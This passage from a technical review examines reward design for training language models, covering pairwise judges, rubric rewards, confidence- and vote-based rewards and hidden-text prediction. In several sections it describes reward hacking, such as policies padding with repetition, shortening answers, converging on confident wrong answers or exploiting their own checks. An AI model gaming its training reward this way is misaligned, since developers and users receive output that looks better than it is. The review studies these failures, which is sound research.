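Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this by training small policies on medical and scientific questions with different instructions for the judge. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the best policy came from a judge that gave its verdict before its critique. The difference was clearest with the weaker of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B. On one set of research questions, the policy trained with it scored 0.414 with the verdict first and 0.371 with the critique first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write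 a mistaken critique and then stick to it. Many other differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the order probably matters little with a good judge.

Comparing two answers avoids another difficulty, which is that a judge has no fixed idea of what a 7 out of 10 means. It may give two good stories the same mark although it could easily say which is better. Motwani and colleagues therefore reward each answer with its share of wins against the other answers in its group:

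$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and $y_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets 0.71. The reward cannot level off near its maximum as the policy improves, because each answer always competes with others from the same policy.

Every pairwise comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether the answers are excellent or terrible. The developer therefore needs another measure to tell whether the policy is improving. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since eight answers form 28 pairs.

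*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version called PPR-GDE that takes less compute. PPR-GDE divides the group into separate pairs and shows each pair to the judge twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. If it picks whichever answer comes first, the result is a tie and neither answer takes part in the update, so a judge that merely favours the first position has no influence on training.

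The loser of each pair receives $-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. The winner receives $\gamma$ times the ratio of the shortest winner's length in the group to its own length. If two winning answers have 100 and 200 tokens, the second receives half the reward of the first. This discourages padding but also penalises a winner whose extra length was useful.

A second term rewards answers that differ in meaning from the rest of their group. Without something like it, reinforcement learning tends to make a model give nearly the same answer every time, which is a serious fault in role play, where Cao and colleagues tested the method. They represent each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, measure its distance from the average of a subgroup, and rescale the distances to run from 0 to 1. They add the two terms, so an unusual answer can regain some of the reward it lost in the comparison.

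On Qwen2.5-3B, PPR-GDE scored 4.99 for staying in character, compared with 4.88 for GRPO with an ordinary score and 4.04 before training. Across three small models, its answers fell into 15 to 47 percent more clusters of meaning than GRPO's, although the untrained models' answers were more varied still. Both methods improved staying in character partly at the expense of general response quality, which fell on Qwen2.5-3B from 3.11 to 2.60 with PPR-GDE and to 2.51 with GRPO.

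The comparisons and the diversity term also depend on each other. When Cao and colleagues replaced the comparisons with ordinary scores but kept the diversity term, the number of clusters more than tripled, from 2.27 to 7.67, while the score for staying in character fell to 4.22. The policy had learned to increase diversity by breaking character. When they removed the diversity term instead, general response quality recovered slightly, from 2.60 to 2.81.

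### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric makes the judge's criteria explicit, whereas a comparison shows only which answer the judge prefers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric has one overall judgement, an analytic rubric has separate marks for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric has yes-or-no questions about single points. Most rubrics that developers use for health advice are atomic, with items such as "names the symptoms that call for a doctor".

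Thousands of questions need these criteria, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write them. For each question, a model such as GPT-4o received a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labeling each one essential, important, optional, or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). This produced about 155,000 criteria for roughly 20,000 medical questions, or 7.5 per question. A person can inspect any of these rubrics but is unlikely to read them all.

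The reference answer matters because writing a standard is harder than applying one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared the two tasks on word lists and computer programs, where they could determine the right result mechanically. In one test, models with 3 to 72 billion parameters either judged single words against a rule, such as containing a double letter, or listed every word that met it. Judging scores rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77, and listing scores from 0.26 to 0.48, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included words and has a perfect score of 1. In programming, models that were good at recognising correct programs wrote test suites that accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, often because the tests checked for requirements that the task did not state.

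Most of the errors in the lists were omissions, which are harder for a reviewer to catch than wrong items because the reviewer has to think of the missing item independently. Models asked to review a list found planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. Letting a model reason before it answered almost eliminated this difference where a simple rule defined the set, but did not reliably help with test suites.

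These experiments did not involve rubrics for essays, and a rubric does not have to list everything a good answer could contain. But a model writing criteria for the sore neck question has to think of the warning signs on its own, and if it misses one, an answer that also misses it loses no points. The judge using the rubric therefore has the advantage of checking rather than producing, but the model writing the rubric does not.

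The judge can apply the rubric in two ways. It can decide on each criterion separately, and a program then adds up the weights with the formula from the first section. Or it can read the whole rubric and give the answer a single score from 1 to 10. With 16 answers to a question and an average of 7.5 criteria, the first method takes about 120 calls to the judge if each call covers one criterion, and the second takes 16. Separate decisions show where an answer lost points. An overall score lets the judge treat one mistake as fatal or give credit for a good point that no criterion mentions, but nobody can check how the judge reached it. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with overall scores and found fixed weights brittle.

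The judge can also rate each criterion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings gave better policies in seven of eight comparisons when the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, but in only three of eight when it was the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. Measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts. Its ratings probably trained better policies anyway because they produce fewer ties. If all eight answers to a question meet the same four criteria, yes-or-no verdicts give them equal rewards and GRPO gets no training signal, while ratings may still separate them. A developer who chose the judge by accuracy alone would have picked true-or-false verdicts, which usually trained worse policies.

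### An answer with one wrong dose

A medical question from Gunjal and colleagues shows what the weighted sum can miss. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical quantity) for a full correction, but doctors should start with about 150 because correcting too fast is dangerous.

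The table uses four of the seven criteria in the published rubric, with their original weights. Answer A explains everything well but recommends 500 mEq. Answer B consists only of "about 150 mEq over the first four hours".

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | +5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only partially at first | +4 | Yes | No |
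| Fails to mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

Answer A would give the patient more than three times the recommended dose, yet it earns more than twice the reward of answer B, which has the right dose. A does even better when all seven criteria are counted, scoring 0.77 to B's 0.18, because the other three criteria concern the calculation and the patient's data. The judge made no mistake, since it marked the dose as wrong and deducted the full 5 points.

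Suppose the policy wrote two more answers to the question, one that gives only the formula (0.29) and one that contains nothing useful (−0.07). A's advantage in GRPO is then +1.41 and B's is 0, so the update makes every token of A more probable, including the wrong dose. If a fully correct answer replaces the useless one, A still has an advantage of +0.30. Over many questions, the policy should eventually learn that correct doses earn more, but until then it mainly learns to write thorough explanations around whatever dose it gives.

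The designers could raise the weight of the dose, but it would have to exceed 10 before B overtook A. They could also add a pitfall for dangerous doses, if they or their model thought of it beforehand. Gunjal and colleagues found that the score on HealthBench was 37.2 percent with or without pitfalls written by a model. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

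*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer gets less than half credit on any essential criterion, so good marks elsewhere cannot make up for the wrong dose. Answer A would then receive nothing, but so would B, because the published rubric also labels the formula as essential. If every answer in the group fails, the rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The rule works well only if the rubric reserves "essential" for points without which an answer is useless or harmful, which here means only the dose.

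### What training with rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics improve on a plain score by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Combining rubrics with an overall score improved on this baseline by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so an increase from 20 to 26 points would be 30 percent. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information.

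A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
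| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points to the plain score, and together they added 12. Much of the benefit of a rubric therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer also does. Model-written rubrics were as good as human-written ones only when the model had a reference answer to work from.

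The HealthBench scores probably overstate the gain, because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. A policy that had learned what this judge scores highly would do well in both. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids this problem by using an answer key. But GPQA-Diamond tests scientific knowledge, so it cannot show how much the written advice improved.

Judges of every size more often preferred a good medical answer to a deliberately damaged version when they were given a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. This matters because a training run needs millions of verdicts, and small judges cost less to run. The result also fits the argument that checking an answer is easier than writing one, because each criterion replaces a hard question about overall quality with an easier one about whether the answer includes a particular point.

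Yu and colleagues at Huawei tried to leave as few decisions as possible to the judge. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, and divided the criteria for grading its answers into two groups. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the value from the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The language model does not see the correct value, because it might copy that instead. For criteria that require an understanding of language, a judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit. The judge sees the text but not the image, so that it cannot work out the solution itself and give credit for something the answer never said.

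As a baseline, Yu and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for the final answer alone. The scores are averages over 15 tests of mathematics, counting, and reading documents or charts. The original model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Final answer only | Robust rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubrics added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. For both methods, the researchers picked the version of the model that did best on these same 15 tests, so all the trained scores are somewhat inflated, but the comparison between them is reasonably fair. The precautions also helped somewhat against answers the researchers wrote to trick the scoring model. It wrongly gave credit on 18.0 percent of criteria, compared with 21.2 percent when it made every decision itself without the program.

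However, every question in these experiments had a known answer, so the results show that rubrics can add useful detail to an answer key, but not that they can replace one. For an essay, the program could check few of the criteria, and the judge would have to assess the rest.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a rubric reward for open-ended requests. The model writes several responses, and a copy of it acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs against several sets of criteria. Some criteria describe general virtues such as clarity and relevance, some forbid particular tricks such as opening with praise for the user's question, and others, written by Moonshot's staff, cover particular kinds of request. To keep the critic reliable, Moonshot continues to train it during the run on tasks whose results a program can check, hoping that better judgement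 there carries over to writing and advice.

Moonshot also notes that because its criteria discourage disclaimers and hedging, the critic may favour answers that sound confident even where the question is ambiguous. The cause of a sore neck, for example, is often unclear, and a policy trained this way might learn not to say so.

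## The case for the model's own confidence and agreement

An intrinsic reward is easy to obtain because it needs no judge, rubric or label. The training program computes it from the probabilities the policy gives to its own tokens, or from how often the policy's answers to the same question agree.

Supporters argue that a pretrained model can often do better than it does in a single answer. It draws each token at random, so an unlucky draw can spoil its answer to a question it would usually get right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model was right 33 percent of the time with two votes, which can't help much because any disagreement is a tie, and 50 percent of the time with 64. Counting votes requires no answer key, so the extra ability was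 already in the model, and training might teach it to use that ability in a single attempt.

Training can do better than the vote. He and colleagues trained the same model on the 30 problems, treating its own majority answers as correct. A single attempt was then right 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for a vote among 1,024 answers from the original model. A model that had only learned to repeat its majority answers would have scored about the same as the vote, so training must have replaced a wrong majority answer with the right one on some problems. This is the best result for intrinsic rewards, but it comes from only 30 problems and a family of models whose pretraining data may have included some test problems.

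### Four ways to compute the reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses majority voting. The policy writes $N$ answers to a question, and a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common of } a_1,\dots,a_N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

EMPO, a method meant to cover free text as well, groups answers that mean the same thing and rewards each one with its group's share of the total:

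$$r_i = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

where $C(y_i)$ is the cluster that contains answer $y_i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times.

| Final answer | Times given | Reward from majority voting | Reward from cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 398 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 418 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

Other methods need only one answer at a time, because they measure how sure the policy was of each token. Intuitor uses self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and the policy's actual distribution for the next token:

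$$r_{\mathrm{cert}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Negative entropy uses the same measure of spread that TRIMMER computed for video frames, but applies it to the next token and reverses the sign:

$$r_{\mathrm{ent}}(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

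Self-certainty and negative entropy both reward the policy for concentrating its probability on few tokens. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a self-certainty of 0.93 and a negative entropy of −0.39, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.01 and −1.09. Long before language models, researchers used the same idea to train image classifiers to be more confident about unlabelled pictures.

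All four rewards assume that confidence or agreement correlates with correctness. The probabilities they depend on change with every update to the policy, whereas the features of video frames do not.

### What repeated updates do to one question

Suppose that 60 percent of a policy's answers to a question agree, and that the reward is majority voting. He and colleagues start from the usual objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. The best policy has the same form as in Bayesian GRPO: it multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An answer with a reward of 1 therefore grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to an answer with a reward of 0. If $p$ is the majority answer's share before the update, its share afterwards is

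$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the factor is about 2.72, so odds of 60 to 40 become 163 to 40, and the share rises to 80 percent. He et al. then make the updated policy the new reference and repeat the step. In what they call sharpening, the share rises to 92 percent after the second full update and 97 percent after the third, and continues towards 100.

The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct. Suppose each of ten questions has a 60 percent majority answer, and the other 40 percent of attempts are right whenever the majority is wrong. If the majority is right on seven questions, sharpening raises accuracy from 54 to 70 percent. If it is right on only four, accuracy falls from 48 to 40 percent, and on the other six the policy no longer produces the correct answers it used to give 40 percent of the time.

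Actual training takes a small step towards each optimum, so it needs many more updates. The theorem also assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update increases its share. He and colleagues checked these assumptions on four problems, drawing 1,024 answers at each update. The most common answer to each problem began with 7 to 15 percent of the samples and had 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50 updates. They give a full proof for majority voting and a sketch for rewards based on probability. Self-certainty needs a separate argument.

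Resetting the reference matters because with a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the share would stop at 80 percent. But developers usually set a much weaker penalty. An experiment by He and colleagues used $\beta = 0.005$, which makes the factor $e^{200}$, so the majority answer can take nearly all the probability even with a fixed reference. In the experiment, this penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

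The reward is therefore misspecified. A policy that always gives the same answer to a given question already gets the highest possible reward, so it does not need to discover a trick.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems in the DAPO-17k collection. The model wrote eight answers per problem and received the majority-voting reward. In a comparison run, the reward came from the true answers. The researchers tested both trained models on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem.

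Early in training, rewards based on majority voting worked as well as rewards based on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then the reward continued to rise while accuracy fell, because the policy's answers increasingly converged on wrong ones. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the size of the update batches, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The policy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Extra votes identify the majority answer more reliably, but they also make the policy converge on it faster. Even under the most stable combination of settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

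The early gains are weaker evidence than they seem that confidence is a good guide. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that other researchers have found random or even incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as true ones. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes the early gains to learning the correct output format. A model that has learned to put its final answer where the scoring program reads it will score higher even if its mathematics has not improved.

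Training on one problem at a time shows how rarely the reward corrects a mistake. He et al. trained a policy separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding answers by their average log-probability per token. After training, they checked the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable token. For 22 problems, this answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the policy only became more certain. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

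He and colleagues trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. Training reinforced those mistakes, but the model also began to solve two problems it had not trained on. The same two had gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so the model's most confident answers to them were usually correct already, and becoming more decisive in general would have been enough to solve them.

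### Short answers, repetition and templates

The rewards all cause sharpening, but He and colleagues found that the policies went wrong in different ways. One reward they tested is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets 0.00003, so the policy learned to write very short answers.

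Averaging over tokens removes this bias but creates one toward repetition. Once a sentence has appeared several times, the model can easily predict the next repetition, so each copy adds low-entropy tokens and improves the average. Policies trained on either of two entropy rewards filled their answers with repeated text. A person would recognise both failures immediately, even without knowing the right answer.

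Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Majority voting compares only final answers, so repeating phrases doesn't increase the policy's reward. But its failure is harder to notice, because a policy that gives the same wrong number eight times may still explain it fluently.

### Which models benefit

Rahman and colleagues tested majority voting and self-certainty on several models with 1,024 training problems. Every model collapsed with self-certainty. Majority voting helped only models that had already trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

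These results support part of the original argument. Intrinsic rewards can only bring out abilities that a model already has, and a specialised model has more of them. To test whether preparation could help a weak model, Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning. Majority voting then produced modest gains, and larger ones if the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on the same problems without the reasoning did not help. This preparation still needs supervision, because the researchers kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, which requires an answer key.

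He and colleagues test a model by measuring how long it takes to collapse. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards from majority voting agree with rewards based on the true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training on true answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and testing all seven used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them on the true answers.

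He and colleagues say that the test needs no true answers, but their own definition depends on how many rewards are correct, which nobody can tell without knowing the answers. A developer could watch for another sign, such as the policy's answers agreeing with each other on every question, but that is a different measure, and a policy also reaches full agreement if all its answers are right.

### Small datasets and shared biases

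The main reply to the criticism is that developers can use intrinsic rewards on a small number of questions. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This makes test-time training attractive, where a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer. On 40 competition problems, the reward and the true accuracy rose together and then levelled off, and the model also improved on a different competition.

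Training stayed stable even when the majority answers were wrong. In another run, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The policy converged on those wrong answers, yet its scores on other problems improved. They suggest that with so few problems the policy memorises individual answers and otherwise changes little. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.

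The sharpening theorem covers one question at a time, so it cannot explain why 512 questions are more dangerous than 32. Ding (2026) proposes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that collapse comes from parameters that many questions share, such as one that might push every answer towards a particular number. Every update changes a shared parameter, whereas a parameter that matters for only one question changes only when that question comes up.

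With more questions, each one comes up less often and takes longer to settle on its own answer. While the questions are still undecided, a small shared bias grows, because once it tips a few majorities towards the same answer the reward strengthens it further. If the questions settle first, they retain different answers. If the bias grows large enough first, they all end up with the same one. In Ding's simplified model, the number of questions at which collapse becomes likely is

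$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. $G$ measures how much the bias can grow before the questions settle, and it is smaller if the model starts out more confident.

Ding simulated questions with two possible answers, where the preferred answer started with a probability of about 62 percent. With $\lambda = 0.1$, accuracy stayed near its initial 80 percent up to a threshold of about 540 questions, above which the model ended up giving the same answer to every question and accuracy fell to 50 percent. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60, so it is a coincidence that the 540-question threshold is close to the range He and colleagues found. The simulated model never collapsed if the preferred answers started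 above about 79 percent.

An experiment with a small neural network gives better evidence for the cause. The network read six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built one version in which swapping the two halves always reversed the answer, so no parameter could push all the answers the same way. This version never collapsed. When Ding added back a strong enough shared bias, nearly every run collapsed.

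The formula was much less useful for predicting collapse in the network. Predictions from the simplified model, adjusted to each network before training, were correct in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network had a $G$ of practically zero, which should have made it safe, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried rewarding the network for using both answers about equally often. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything but settled on another arbitrary rule, and accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the theory offers a plausible explanation for the effect of dataset size but does not show how many questions would be safe.

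Shared parameters may also explain why training sometimes does better than the original majority vote. An update on one question can correct the answer to another if both need the same kind of reasoning, and Ding's theory includes such a connection, which protects against collapse. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether the helpful or the harmful influence will be stronger.

### Combining agreement with confidence

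Another reply is to combine rewards that fail in different ways. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found that a policy trained only on self-certainty ended up with fixed templates of about 100 tokens. One trained only on the size of answer clusters wrote longer and more random text. They therefore gave each answer the average of the two rewards:

$$A_i = 0.5\,\hat{R}_{\mathrm{cluster}}(i) + 0.5\,\hat{R}_{\mathrm{cert}}(i)$$

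The hats mean that the program first normalises each reward within its group, as GRPO does. Without this step, self-certainty had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as agreement, because its values vary over a wider range. Joarder and colleagues also added a penalty on the 2 percent of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, to keep the policy trying different answers.

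Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics problems and tested on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. By the end of training, the policies with a single reward fell to 0 percent. The policy with both rewards and the penalty kept 88.9 percent of its best score after 340 steps, close to a policy trained on true answers.

This is a large improvement, but it may only postpone the collapse. At 126 problems per step, the run covered about 43,000 problems including repeats, while the most stable run by He and colleagues covered about 68,000 before collapsing. Without the penalty, the version with the two rewards broke down at around step 240. A policy that gives the same wrong answer every time, with complete confidence, would still get the highest score on both rewards.

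### When there is no final answer to count

These experiments cover mathematics, science, programming and small puzzles, where a program can compare final answers. He and colleagues acknowledge that many general tasks have no suitable basis for a vote. Eight replies to the person with the sore neck will all be worded differently, so exact matching would put each in its own cluster and give them all the same reward.

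EMPO tries to solve this by grouping replies by meaning, but it can still give worse advice a higher reward. Suppose five of eight replies recommend better posture and breaks, two also list the symptoms that need a doctor, and one recommends strong painkillers. The five incomplete replies get 0.625 each and the two best get only 0.25, so training teaches the policy to leave out those symptoms. The dangerous reply gets the lowest reward, which suggests that agreement may be better at discouraging unusual mistakes than at finding the best advice. Rewarding agreement would discourage originality in creative writing in the same way.

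The success of clustering in mathematics is weak evidence that it will work on free text. On mathematics problems, as Joarder and colleagues note, EMPO also compares final answers by exact match. With free text, a model has to decide whether two replies mean the same thing, and it can make mistakes like any other judge. The replies also all come from one policy, so they are not independent and can share its errors. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes such correlated errors as a risk that grows as a reward depends less on independent evidence.

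Self-certainty and entropy are easy to compute for an essay, but good writing does not require the model to be confident about each next word. Many different words could begin the next paragraph of a good essay, so a good policy should often be uncertain there. Stock phrases earn a higher reward because they are easier to predict.

Voting can still help with parts of an open-ended answer. The question about sodium bicarbonate, for example, calls for a particular dose, and a program could reward the dose that most samples recommend while a judge scores the explanation. This would add a check on the number that matters most, but it would also reinforce a wrong dose if the model usually gives one.

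Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for agreement among labels instead of answers. Suppose a developer has a thousand pairs of replies to health questions and wants to label the better one in each pair. The method searches for mutually predictable labels, meaning the model can predict each label well from the others. If most of the replies labelled better mention warning signs, a label that marks a reply without them as better in a similar pair is hard to predict, so changing it makes the set more coherent. The labels can then be used to train a reward model.

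This suits essays and advice better than voting does, because a label is only a word or two even if the replies run to several pages. If the developer also fixes the labels before reinforcement learning begins, the policy cannot raise its reward just by becoming more certain. But coherent labels can be wrong. The simple rule "the longer reply is better" would make every label easy to predict, perhaps easier than a subtle standard of good advice would. A reward model trained on such labels would reward padding, and there would be no human labels to correct it.

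He et al. expect more from rewards that depend on something outside the policy's confidence, such as a program's result or unlabelled text. In one of their experiments, a model checked its own solutions to puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit the checks and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then improved. The share of solved puzzles rose throughout. However, checking a sum is a well-defined task that a small model can learn to do reliably, and judging the quality of an essay is much less well defined.

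## The case for unlabelled text and video as the check

Supporters of self-supervised rewards hide part of an existing text or video and reward the policy for whatever helps to predict the hidden part. They use existing material because the policy cannot change it, whereas the policy can change its own confidence and writes everything that a judge reads. He et al. point out that the hidden part does not depend on the model's internal state, and that unlabelled text runs to trillions of tokens.

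An experiment in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows why it matters who wrote the text being scored. A policy received a bonus for responses to which a reference model assigned high probability. The average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the rated quality of the responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The responses also grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive, as answers did under the entropy rewards. Repetition would not have helped if the reference model had instead scored a hidden passage by another author.

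### Scoring reasoning by a hidden passage

Suppose a health leaflet contains the sentence "See a doctor promptly if your arm feels numb", and a program hides the last four words. The policy reads the leaflet up to that point and writes some reasoning about what might follow. The program then feeds the real words to a language model one at a time and records the probability the model gave to each. The reward for the reasoning $z$ is the gain in log-probability:

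$$r(z) = \log p(\text{passage} \mid \text{context}, z) - \log p(\text{passage} \mid \text{context})$$

In the table, reasoning A is that a trapped nerve in the neck can cause arm symptoms, and reasoning B is about the height of the screen. Each word counts as one token.

| | your | arm | feels | numb | Whole passage | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | −7.8 | – |
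| Reasoning A | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.0100 | −4.6 | +3.2 |
| Reasoning B | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | −8.5 | −0.7 |

Reasoning A makes the passage 25 times as likely, so its reward is the natural logarithm of 25, about 3.2. Reasoning B halves the probability, so its reward is negative. GRPO would make reasoning like A more probable. A earns its reward even though the model would still write these exact four words only one time in a hundred, so the policy can earn reward for partial progress.

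### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, use a stricter version. The policy reasons and then predicts how the text continues, usually by one token. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the real text and 0 otherwise. They argue that such a simple rule leaves less room for reward hacking than a learned reward model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and skipped tokens that a smaller model could easily guess.

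On the hardest remaining tokens, the original model predicted 20.4 percent correctly without reasoning first, and the trained model predicted 23.8 percent correctly after reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent. The method could in principle use any text, but this experiment used only mathematics, where reasoning often determines the next token. In an essay, several words could follow equally well, and exact matching would reward only the one the author chose.

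Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, reward the gain in log-probability instead. They pick one random token in each document, let the policy reason several times before predicting it, and compare each prediction with that of a slightly older copy of the model that does not reason. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of academic papers, textbooks and web pages. It then averaged 36.0 percent on mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9 percent for the same model after ordinary training on the same text.

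Writing out the reasoning takes a lot of compute, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran ordinary training on 35 times as much text to match the compute. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4 percent to 38.0. But after both versions of the small model went through the same further training, RLP's lead fell from 5.2 points to 2.6, and on a 12-billion-parameter model, its lead over the standard version fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Later training probably teaches much of the same ability.

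The comparison copy's lag behind the model was not what kept the policy from gaming the reward in these runs, though Hatamizadeh and colleagues give preventing reward hacking as one reason for it. Their algorithm, like GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The copy's prediction is the same for every piece of reasoning in the group, so it cancels out of the update.

### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

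*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) applied the idea to fiction, which is much closer to the tasks that lack a good reward. The policy reads a summary of a novel so far, descriptions of the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then writes a detailed plan for that next chapter. The story generator, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the plan, and a program measures how well the generator predicts the real chapter.

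Gurung and Lapata use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model on average. For a chapter $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, story information $x$ and plan $a$, the perplexity and the percentage improvement are

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)\right), \qquad I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

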